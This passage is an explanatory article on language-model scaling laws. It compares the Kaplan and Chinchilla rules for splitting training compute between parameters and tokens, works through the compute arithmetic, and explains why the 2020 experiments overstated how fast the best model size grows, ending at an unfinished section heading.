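# How much training compute the switch from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling saves

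## Training compute, model size and data

Scaling laws for language models are formulas that relate a model's error to its size, the amount of text it is trained on and the amount of computation used in training. Developers use them to plan large training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that a developer usually knows in advance how many chips it can use and for how long, and can typically do only one run at full size. The developer therefore has to get the balance between model size and amount of text roughly right the first time.

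Two papers give different advice on how to split training compute between model size and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study mostly from OpenAI, concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded in 2022 that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They tested this on a model named Chinchilla, which gave the rule its name. A developer who switches from the 2020 advice to the 2022 advice can reach the same quality with less compute.

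### Parameters, tokens and loss

Both papers study transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer's parameters are the numbers that training gradually adjusts. Their count, N, is the usual measure of a model's size.

The two papers count parameters differently. Every model has a table with a row of numbers for each entry in its vocabulary, and these numbers are its embedding parameters. Kaplan and colleagues leave them out of N because their results then fall on cleaner curves, while Hoffmann and colleagues include them. The difference is small in a model with many billions of parameters but large in a tiny one. For example, one of Kaplan and colleagues' models has two layers, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, so it has about 0.4 million parameters outside the embedding table and about 6.4 million inside it.

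A model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation. Kaplan and colleagues' dataset held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model processes in training.

At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave 50,257 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8, while a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the correct token.

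No model can bring the loss to zero, because many sentences can continue in several reasonable ways. The irreducible loss, written E, is the part that no amount of parameters or data removes. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69 for their data. It varies with the dataset and is hard to estimate precisely. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates from other studies that range from 1.68 to 2.01.

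### Counting the operations

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The customary unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A simple approximation gives C from the other two quantities:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter per token, nearly all of them in matrix multiplications. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one number and the product is added to a running sum, which makes two operations. The backward pass then works out how each parameter should change. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a textbook chapter from Google DeepMind, shows that this pass takes two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One gives the effect of each parameter on the loss, and the other gives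 the effect of the layer's inputs, which is used in the calculation for the layer before it. The backward pass therefore takes four operations per parameter per token, bringing the total to six.

Companies that must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act may choose their own method, within a 30% margin of error. The European Commission (2025) gives the same approximation as one option for some large language models. One worked example in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* is a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

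6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOPs

If a model trains on the same text more than once, every pass counts toward D. In another of the Commission's examples, a model made 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

The 6ND approximation is accurate enough for the calculations that follow. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in full for six models, from 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and got between 0.99 and 1.10 times the value of 6ND. Most of what the formula omits is the compute for attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in the passage. According to How To Scale Your Model, the ratio of this compute to the rest is roughly the passage length divided by eight times the model's width, so attention adds about 3% for a model of width 8,192 and passages of 2,048 tokens. The formula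 also assumes a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so N should be the number each token uses.

Older papers sometimes give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day equals 10^15 operations per second sustained for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs.

### Power laws and the best split

In a power law, one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent, so multiplying the second by a given number always multiplies the first by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with ample data and training, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model grows from 1 million to 2 million parameters or from 1 billion to 2 billion. On a chart with logarithmic axes,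 a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

Hoffmann and colleagues combined two power laws with an irreducible loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, where N includes embedding parameters.

Since C ≈ 6ND, a fixed compute budget fixes the product of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), so a model with ten times the parameters can train on only a tenth of the tokens. The table shows five combinations of N and D for which the formula gives 6 × 10^21 FLOPs.

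| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, with E = 1.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 10 trillion | 0.774 | 0.094 | 2.558 |
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 0.354 | 0.179 | 2.223 |
| 4 billion | 250 billion | 0.221 | 0.264 | 2.175 |
| 10 billion | 100 billion | 0.162 | 0.342 | 2.193 |
| 100 billion | 10 billion | 0.074 | 0.651 | 2.415 |

The smallest model is trained on far more text than it can use, and the largest on far too little. Loss is lowest in between, at about 4 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that loss fell and then rose with model size in real training runs at each of nine compute budgets. A run is compute-optimal if it has the lowest loss possible for its training compute.

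The loss changes little near its minimum. Going from 4 billion parameters to 10 billion raises it by less than 0.02, so a moderate error in the split between model size and data does little harm, though a large one raises the loss much more. The flat curve also makes the exact minimum hard to locate. This formula gives about 60 tokens per parameter for the budget in the table, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods give about 20, which has become the usual rule of thumb.

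Chinchilla is a full-size example of the trade-off between model size and data. It has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while DeepMind's earlier model Gopher has 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, training took about 5.0 × 10^23 FLOPs for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, close enough for Hoffmann and colleagues to treat them as the same budget. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla also used a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the parameters) and a slightly different tokenizer, so the split between parameters and tokens was not the only change.

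The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of a model also cares about the cost of running it, which is lower for a smaller model. Many developers therefore overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more tokens than is compute-optimal. One of the European Commission's examples is a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter.

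### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A difference in loss is hard to interpret by itself. Few people could say whether an improvement of 0.05 is large. It is easier to ask how much extra compute the old method would need to match the new one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named this quantity the compute-equivalent gain. They used it for improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but it applies equally well to training itself. The calculation has three steps:

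1. Take a model made with the new method and note its training compute and its loss.
2. Find the training compute that the old method needs to reach the same loss.
3. Divide the old method's compute by the new method's.

If the old method needs 4 × 10^23 FLOPs to reach a given loss and the new method needs 10^23, the new method uses a quarter of the compute, and its gain is 4.

The same steps can be used to calculate how much compute a bad split between parameters and tokens wastes. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the table takes 6 × 10^21 FLOPs to reach a loss of 2.415. According to the same formula, a compute-optimal run reaches that loss with about 4.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, so correcting the split reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 14. For the 10-billion-parameter model, the factor is only about 1.3.

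Davidson and colleagues assume that the old method is already compute-optimal. That assumption does not apply when the allocation rule itself changes. In that case, the old method means training under the old rule, including whatever compute that rule wastes.

Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over an older method. A run of 10^23 FLOPs with a gain of 4 has an effective compute of 4 × 10^23 FLOPs, meaning the older method would need four times the compute to perform as well. Readers can interpret the figure only if they know which older method it refers to. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses effective compute to track improvements in training methods relative to a reference year.

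So far the gain has been treated as a single number, which is adequate for improvements that help about as much in small runs as in large ones. Other improvements are scale-dependent, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* defines as lowering the loss by more, relative to earlier methods, at larger amounts of compute. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, makes a similar distinction and notes that some scale-dependent advances give little benefit in small runs or even do harm.

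In experiments on small models, Gundlach and colleagues found both gains that grow with scale and gains that stay roughly constant. An LSTM, an older type of network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it, which takes larger runs. Undoing several later refinements of the transformer barely changed the slope of its scaling curve, which suggests that their gain is roughly constant.

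Gundlach and colleagues therefore write a scale-dependent gain as a function of compute, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new method reaches the same loss with C/f(C). A figure such as "a gain of 4" is the value of the function at one budget, so it should be given with that budget and with the method the budget refers to. Gundlach and colleagues use the old method's compute, while Davidson and colleagues use the new method's. In the example above, the same gain of 4 belongs to 4 × 10^23 FLOPs under the first convention and to 10^23 under the second. The distinction would not matter if the gain were constant.

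The difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules depends on scale because their exponents differ. Under the Kaplan rule, the best number of parameters (excluding embeddings) grows with training compute C as about C^0.73 and the number of tokens as about C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on about 1.9 times as many tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, parameters (including embeddings) and tokens each grow as about C^0.5, so both should increase by a factor of about 3.2, which keeps the ratio near 20 tokens per parameter.

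How much compute does the change of rule save, and at what scale?

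## How the two rules were measured

The saving depends on the exact numbers in each rule, which come from experiments. Both teams trained many models, found the model size that gave the lowest loss at each of several compute budgets, and fitted a power law to those sizes. They differed in the sizes of the models they trained, how they trained them and how they identified the best size.

### The 2020 experiments

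Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. They used WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and kept back 660 million tokens to measure the loss on unseen text.

Almost all the runs used a batch size of 2^19 (524,288) tokens, meaning the model processed that many tokens for each update of its parameters. The standard run lasted 250,000 updates, or about 131 billion tokens, which is nearly six passes over the dataset. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, followed a fixed schedule. It rose during the first 3,000 updates, called warmup, then fell along a cosine curve to zero at the end of the run.

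With runs this long, the team did not need to train a separate model for each compute budget. They could read the loss off each run partway through. A model with N parameters and batch size B has used up a budget C after C/(6NB) updates. For example, a model with 100 million parameters reaches 10^19 FLOPs after about 32,000 updates, while a model with 1 billion parameters gets there after about 3,200, shortly after warmup ends. At each budget, the team compared the models at that point and noted which size had the lowest loss. The power law through these points is:

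N = 1.6 × 10^9 × (C / (8.64 × 10^19))^0.88

The constant 8.64 × 10^19 is one petaflop/s-day, and the law gives 1.6 billion parameters for that budget. The best model becomes about 7.6 times as large for every tenfold increase in compute.

### The correction for batch size

Kaplan and colleagues did not use this law for their advice, because a single batch size cannot suit every run. Large batches are convenient because many chips can work on them in parallel. Up to a point, doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of updates, so the total compute hardly changes. Beyond that point, extra tokens in each batch barely reduce the number of updates, and most of the additional compute is wasted.

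The critical batch size marks the change from one situation to the other. To reach a given loss, a run needs some number of updates, S, and some number of tokens, E. Earlier work at OpenAI had found that the two trade off as follows:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

Training takes the fewest updates, S_min, with extremely large batches and the fewest tokens, E_min, with extremely small ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of both updates and tokens.

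Kaplan's team measured the critical batch size for their own models and found that it depends on the loss rather than directly on the model's size. It is roughly 2 × 10^8 / L^4.8 tokens, so it grows as the loss falls. From it they estimated C_min, the compute that each run would have needed with very small batches:

C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

The table applies this formula to the fixed batch of 524,288 tokens.

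| Loss | Critical batch size | C divided by C_min |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94,000 tokens | 6.6 |
| 4 | 272,000 tokens | 2.9 |
| 3 | 1.07 million tokens | 1.5 |

The correction is therefore largest for the smallest runs, which end at a high loss. It moves those runs to much lower compute and leaves the largest ones nearly where they were. The same range of model sizes now covers a wider range of compute, so the best size grows more slowly. The corrected law is the one usually meant by the Kaplan rule:

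N = 1.3 × 10^9 × (C_min / (8.64 × 10^19))^0.73

Kaplan and colleagues also derived the exponent from an equation that predicts loss from model size and the number of updates, and got 0.71. According to the same equation, a compute-efficient run stops while the loss is still about 10% above the level the model would reach with unlimited training. The team guessed that researchers usually trained to within about 2% of that level. They estimated that a model 2.7 times as large could reach the same loss with 65% less compute if its developer stopped early. They therefore advised training very large models on relatively little text.

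Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced both laws in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, using 16 newer models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. With the batch size, warmup and method of counting compute from 2020, they got exponents of 0.86 and 0.84 on two datasets. Choosing a suitable batch size for each model, while keeping the old warmup and counting method, lowered the exponent to 0.72. This is close to the 0.73 from the 2020 correction, which was calculated rather than measured in training runs. The warmup and counting method account for the remaining gap between 0.73 and 0.5.

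### Tokens under the Kaplan rule

The 2020 paper has a separate law for the number of training tokens:

D = 2 × 10^10 × (C_min / (8.64 × 10^19))^0.27

Nearly all of this growth in training data comes from larger batches. The best batch size grows as C_min^0.24 and the number of updates as C_min^0.03, an exponent so small that its true value may be zero. With a thousand times the compute, a developer would train a model about 155 times as large, with batches about 5 times as large and only about 23% more updates.

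There is a complication in applying these laws to a real budget. When C_min is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs, they give 1.3 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. By the 6ND formula, such a run takes 1.56 × 10^20 FLOPs, nearly twice C_min. The difference arises because the token law assumes training at the critical batch size, which takes twice the minimum compute. (The paper's main text has 4 × 10^10 tokens in place of 2 × 10^10, but the formula printed beside it, 2C_min/(6N), works out at 2.2 × 10^10.)

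A developer with a budget C can therefore apply the Kaplan rule in two ways. The simpler way is to put the whole budget into the formula for N, as Porian and colleagues do when they write out the law. The other is to put in half the budget, assuming the run will use the critical batch size. Halving the budget makes the recommended model about 40% smaller, which is enough to affect any estimate of the saving.

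The rule is also used far beyond the range of the experiments behind it. The largest model that Kaplan's team trained had 1.5 billion parameters, which is the optimal size under the rule at about 10^20 FLOPs. Anything above that is extrapolation, and the team knew that the rule had to fail at some scale. At around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, their law for compute predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows for the amount of text used under the rule. They warned that this point could be ten times higher or lower, a range that includes Gopher and Chinchilla, at 5 to 6 × 10^23 FLOPs.

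### The 2022 experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with about 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many in Kaplan's 2020 study had fewer than 100 million. The training text came from MassiveText, DeepMind's mixture of web pages, books, news and code, and no scaling run used all of it.

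The Chinchilla researchers also set the learning-rate schedule separately for each run, so that the rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run. In test runs, schedules more than 25% longer than the run clearly raised the final loss. The researchers then used three methods to look for the best split between parameters and tokens.

**Lowest point on the training curves.** This method resembles the one from 2020, except that the team trained each model size four times, with the longest schedule 16 times as long as the shortest. The models ranged from 70 million to 10 billion parameters. The team smoothed the loss curves and found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 compute values. They recorded that model's size and the number of tokens it had processed by then. Every selected point lay in the last 15% of its run, when the learning rate had almost finished falling. Power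 laws fitted to these points had an exponent of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens.

**Curves at equal compute.** The second method uses only the loss at the end of each run:

1. Choose a compute budget. The team used nine, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.
2. Train models of different sizes, giving each the number of tokens that uses up the budget exactly.
3. Plot final loss against model size, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the best size.
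4. Repeat for the other budgets and fit a power law to the best sizes.

The exponents were 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. The same procedure gave 0.50 for both on C4, a public collection of web text, and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code from GitHub, so the result does not depend much on the kind of text. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) describes this method as arguably the most widely adopted of the three. It also shows that fitting a parabola, which only approximates the true curve, introduces systematic errors, and that these errors carry into the extrapolation when experiments are poorly designed.

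**A fitted loss formula.** For the third method, the team fitted L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses from all the runs. They chose the five constants to make the predicted and observed losses match as closely as possible, with a measure of error that gives little weight to outliers. The best split then follows from the formula. Suppose a developer makes a model 1% larger and trains it on 1% fewer tokens, so that compute stays the same. The loss from limited size falls by about α percent of itself, and the loss from limited data rises by about β percent of itself. At the best split the two changes cancel:

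α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The 4-billion-parameter model in the earlier table comes close to meeting this condition: the two sides are 0.34 × 0.221 ≈ 0.075 and 0.28 × 0.264 ≈ 0.074. Combining the condition with C = 6ND gives a power law for the best size:

N = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α + β) and G = (αA/(βB))^(1/(α + β))

With the published constants, G is about 1.34 and a is about 0.45. The paper reports 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

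### How well the three methods agree

The exponents differ only slightly, but the effect grows over a long extrapolation. The last column of the table shows how many tokens each method prescribes for a model with 1 trillion parameters.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Tokens for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 21 trillion |
| Equal compute | 0.49 | 0.51 | 27 trillion |
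| Loss formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 94 trillion |
| Kaplan rule | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.26 trillion |

All three methods give results far from the Kaplan rule, but the loss formula gives more than four times as many tokens as the training curves. The paper's margins of error do not account for this difference because they reflect only the choice of runs, not the choice of method. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated each fit on random subsets of their data, the exponent for parameters mostly stayed between 0.488 and 0.502 with the training curves and between 0.454 and 0.455 with the loss formula.

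The team's explanation is that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than a straight power law would suggest. The loss formula picks up more of this slowdown because it gives more weight to the larger runs. If the slowdown is real, even the Chinchilla rule may recommend models that are too large at very high budgets.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked another possible weakness, the 2022 paper's parameter counts. The paper lists counts and dimensions for 50 models, but calculating the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula gives a different number for every model, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. The team refitted the loss formula with three versions of the counts, using later code that corrects the original fit. The best ratio stayed close to 20 tokens per parameter each time.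 It fell by only about 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, which supports the rule of a constant ratio.

### Direct tests

Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two rules directly at 10^21 FLOPs. For this budget, they calculated a best size of 4.68 billion parameters from the 2020 paper and 2.86 billion from their own training curves. They then trained models of 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion parameters with the same batch size, peak learning rate and depth-to-width ratio. The smaller model finished with the lower loss, though their loss formula predicts a difference of only about 0.02.

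The figure of 4.68 billion parameters matches what the Kaplan rule gives for half the compute budget. For the full budget, the rule gives about 7.8 billion, and a model that size would have performed even worse.

The better-known test is the comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla. For Gopher's budget, the three methods put the best size between 40 and 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the upper end, partly because of how much text it had. Besides its lead on MMLU, Chinchilla did as well as Gopher or better on each of these tests:

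| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |
| BIG-bench, average of 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Natural Questions, with 64 examples in the prompt | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.8% | 81.8% |

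Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the two WikiText-103 scores differ by about 0.08 in loss. Chinchilla also predicted the text better in all 19 parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection. Hoffmann and colleagues advise some caution with these results because Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text, so its training data is more likely to include the test passages. They put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects and worse in four, and BIG-bench, where it did worse on four of the 62 tasks.

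The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla is strong evidence that Gopher was too large for its compute budget. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because some of Chinchilla's improvement came from other changes. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, switching to Chinchilla's optimizer and keeping a more precise copy of the parameters clearly lowered the loss. DeepMind also trained each of the large models only once and tested no sizes in between.

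Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla also doesn't measure a compute-equivalent gain. It gives the difference in performance at one compute budget, whereas the gain depends on how the old method performs with a larger one. The published loss formula gives a loss of 1.993 for Gopher and 1.937 for Chinchilla. If DeepMind had kept Gopher at 280 billion parameters and trained it for longer, the formula predicts that it would have matched Chinchilla after about 750 billion tokens, with roughly 2.1 times Chinchilla's compute. If DeepMind had instead kept to 300 billion tokens and enlarged the model, the predicted loss could never have fallen below 1.941, so no amount of compute would have been enough to match Chinchilla. The gain could therefore be about 2 or infinite, depending on whether the extra compute went to more tokens or a larger model.

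Gopher does not follow the Kaplan rule exactly either. For its compute budget, the rule gives about 800 billion parameters if the formula uses the whole budget, or about 485 billion if it uses half. The comparison is therefore between Chinchilla and a model already smaller than the rule recommends.

### What each rule gives at 10^21 and 10^23 FLOPs

Under the Chinchilla rule, D is 20 times N, so C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². The best size is the square root of C/120. For 10^21 FLOPs:

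N = √(10^21 / 120) ≈ 2.9 × 10^9

D = 20 × N ≈ 5.8 × 10^10

For the Kaplan rule, the first step is to express the budget in petaflop/s-days:

10^21 / (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 11.57

N = 1.3 × 10^9 × 11.57^0.73 ≈ 7.8 × 10^9

D = 10^21 / (6 × 7.8 × 10^9) ≈ 2.1 × 10^10

The token counts here come from C = 6ND, not the separate token law, so that every run in the comparison uses exactly the same compute. The next table includes both readings of the Kaplan rule, the uncorrected law (exponent 0.88), and the published loss formula.

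| Budget and rule | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^21 FLOPs** | | | |
| Uncorrected 2020 law | 13.8 billion | 12 billion | 0.9 |
| Kaplan rule, whole budget | 7.8 billion | 21 billion | 2.8 |
| Kaplan rule, half budget | 4.7 billion | 36 billion | 7.6 |
| Chinchilla rule | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 20 |
| Published loss formula | 1.8 billion | 91 billion | 50 |
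| **10^23 FLOPs** | | | |
| Uncorrected 2020 law | 794 billion | 21 billion | 0.03 |
| Kaplan rule, whole budget | 224 billion | 74 billion | 0.3 |
| Kaplan rule, half budget | 135 billion | 123 billion | 0.9 |
| Chinchilla rule | 29 billion | 577 billion | 20 |
| Published loss formula | 14.6 billion | 1.1 trillion | 78 |

When the formula uses the whole compute budget, the Kaplan rule gives a model 2.7 times as large as the Chinchilla rule does at 10^21 FLOPs and 7.8 times as large at 10^23. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the number of training tokens by about 3.5 under the Kaplan rule and by 10 under the Chinchilla rule.

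The two rules treat embeddings differently, but this matters little at these sizes. In one of DeepMind's 3-billion-parameter models, the embedding table holds about 3% of the parameters.

Extrapolation is a larger source of doubt. The 224-billion-parameter model is about 150 times as large as any that Kaplan and colleagues trained. The budget of 10^23 FLOPs is about 33 times the highest in the equal-compute experiments behind the Chinchilla rule, although Chinchilla itself provides one check at a larger scale.

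## Why the 2020 measurement gave a different rule

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues suggested why their exponent for model size, about 0.50, was so far below the Kaplan rule's 0.73. In 2024, Porian and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment, correcting one setting at a time until the exponent matched the Chinchilla rule. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla loss formula to calculate the exponent it implies for small models when embedding parameters are not counted.

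A mistake in measuring an allocation rule changes the exponent only if its effect varies with scale, because the exponent comes from comparing small budgets with large ones. For example, Porian and colleagues found that including the compute for attention barely changes the exponents. In the models they trained, attention adds between 10% and 21% to the compute, with no steady trend from small models to large ones.

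### Repeating the 2020 experiment

Porian and colleagues analyzed more than 900 training runs on OpenWebText2, which resembles the text from the 2020 study, and RefinedWeb, which resembles the web pages in DeepMind's mixture. They used 12 compute budgets, doubling from 1.25 × 10^16 to 2.56 × 10^19 FLOPs. As in the earlier studies, they fitted a power law relating the best model size to the compute budget.

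The first row of the table uses the batch size, learning-rate schedule and parameter count from 2020. Each later row adds a correction, except the last, which replaces the matched decay with a constant learning rate after warmup.

| Experiment | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 settings | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Last layer's compute counted | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
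| Shorter warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by model size, no decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

Neither the quality of the fit nor the margin of error shows that anything is wrong. On RefinedWeb, R² (a measure of fit with a maximum of 1) is 0.999 in the first row and 0.997 in the last. The 95% confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.85 with the 2020 settings and 0.49 to 0.50 with the tuned ones. It is narrow in both cases because it reflects noise in the measurements and not a bad choice of settings.

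The number of tokens per parameter is a better warning sign. With the 2020 settings, the best ratio falls from over 1,500 at the smallest compute budgets to 8 at the largest. Such a large change suggests a problem with the smallest runs.

### Count the last layer's compute

A language model's last layer produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary. Like the embedding table at the input, it has a row of numbers for each entry, and some models use the same table for both. The input needs almost no arithmetic because the model only looks up a row, but the last layer has to multiply every number in the table for every token.

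Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of their parameter count, which also left out the compute for the last layer. Porian and colleagues suggest they did this because the 2020 models shared one embedding table between input and output. The omission matters most in small models. The smallest model in the 2024 experiments has 5.17 million parameters with the last layer and 0.33 million without it, so the 2020 method undercounts its compute by a factor of about 16. The largest has 902 million with the last layer and 826 million without it, a difference of only 8%.

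The undercount raises the exponent even if the team has found the right models. Suppose that 20 tokens per parameter is best at every scale, and compare the smallest and largest models:

| | Smallest model | Largest model | Growth | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with last layer | 5.17 million | 902 million | 174 times | |
| Compute, with last layer | 3.2 × 10^15 | 9.8 × 10^19 | 30,000 times | 0.50 |
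| Parameters, without last layer | 0.33 million | 826 million | 2,500 times | |
| Compute, without last layer | 2.1 × 10^14 | 8.9 × 10^19 | 430,000 times | 0.60 |

The undercount also biases the comparison between models toward small ones. Without the last layer, the two smallest models have 0.33 million and 1.05 million parameters, so at the same nominal compute budget the smaller one trains on 3.2 times as many tokens. It actually uses only 31% less compute per token, so it gets about 2.2 times as much actual compute in total. Between the two largest models, the smaller one's advantage is only 3%. Small models therefore look too good at low budgets, and the best model size appears to grow too steeply as the budget increases.

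Counting the last layer's compute reduced the exponent on RefinedWeb from 0.835 to 0.706. The simplest check for this problem is to compare the omitted share of compute in the smallest and largest models.

### Keep the warmup short

The 2020 warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens. This is only 1.2% of a full run, so it does no harm to a model that trains to the end. But the measurement uses losses from partway through the runs, and at low budgets many of these were recorded during the warmup.

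At 10^17 FLOPs, for example, a model with 10 million parameters has processed about 1.7 billion tokens and has just finished its warmup. A model with 30 million parameters has processed only 0.56 billion, and its learning rate is still about a third of the peak. The larger model might do better with a suitable warmup, but here it is at a disadvantage. At higher budgets, all the competing models have finished warming up, so this disadvantage disappears. The measured best size therefore grows faster with compute, which makes the power law steeper.

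The problem is that the warmup lasted 3,000 updates, and a chart in the 2020 paper shows that the best training length at many compute budgets was close to that or shorter.

Porian and colleagues instead gave each model one warmup token per parameter, so a model with 10 million parameters warmed up for 10 million tokens. The best training length was then always at least five times the warmup, and the exponent on RefinedWeb fell from 0.706 to 0.602.

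The exact warmup length is not critical. In a test with a 108-million-parameter model trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, the loss was 3.532 with one warmup token per parameter, 3.528 with two and 3.536 with four. It rose to 3.586 with 16 warmup tokens per parameter, or about 1.7 billion tokens, which is close to the warmup length used in the 2020 measurement.

### Learning-rate decay matters less than it seemed

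Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. The 2020 experiments used a long schedule, so a model that had processed only a few billion tokens still had a high learning rate, and its loss was higher than it would have been with a schedule that matched the length of its training run. They argued that this made training on less data look worse than it is, and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

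Their tests show that an overlong schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best model size. If the schedule raises the loss by about the same amount for every model at a given compute budget, the best size stays the same. This is roughly what happened in the 2020 setup. In the reproduction, the best training length was never more than 10 billion tokens, and by then the long schedule had lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. All the candidates for the best model were therefore trained at a nearly constant learning rate.

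Porian and colleagues tested whether mismatched learning rate decay explained the difference. At each compute budget, they trained models with a schedule that decayed the learning rate to 1% of its peak exactly when the budget ran out. The exponent on RefinedWeb fell only from 0.602 to 0.571. Their final experiment reached 0.497 without any decay, so matched decay is not necessary to get the Chinchilla exponent.

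Pearce and Song reached a similar result with much smaller models, counting all parameters and choosing the best learning rate for each size:

| Learning-rate schedule | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.49 |
| One cosine decay for each model, as in 2020 | 0.46 |
| Six decay lengths for each model, similar to 2022 | 0.49 |

Switching from the 2020 learning-rate schedule to the 2022 one slightly raised the exponent, but under DeepMind's explanation it should have fallen. Using the same learning rate for all model sizes, with no decay, had a larger effect and gave an exponent of 0.58.

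Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right if they meant the whole learning-rate schedule, which includes the warmup. However, the test they pointed to varied only the decay. They also mentioned that many of the 2020 models were very small. This explanation has held up better, because the miscounted compute and the long warmup both cause the largest errors in small models.

Learning rate decay is still worth using in the final training run because it lowers the loss substantially, and the benefit grows with compute. For measuring the best split between model size and data, a constant learning rate takes less compute because one run can supply results for many budgets. Porian and colleagues used 1.54 × 10^20 FLOPs per experiment with a constant rate, compared with 2.99 × 10^20 with matched decay.

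### Tune the optimizer for each model size

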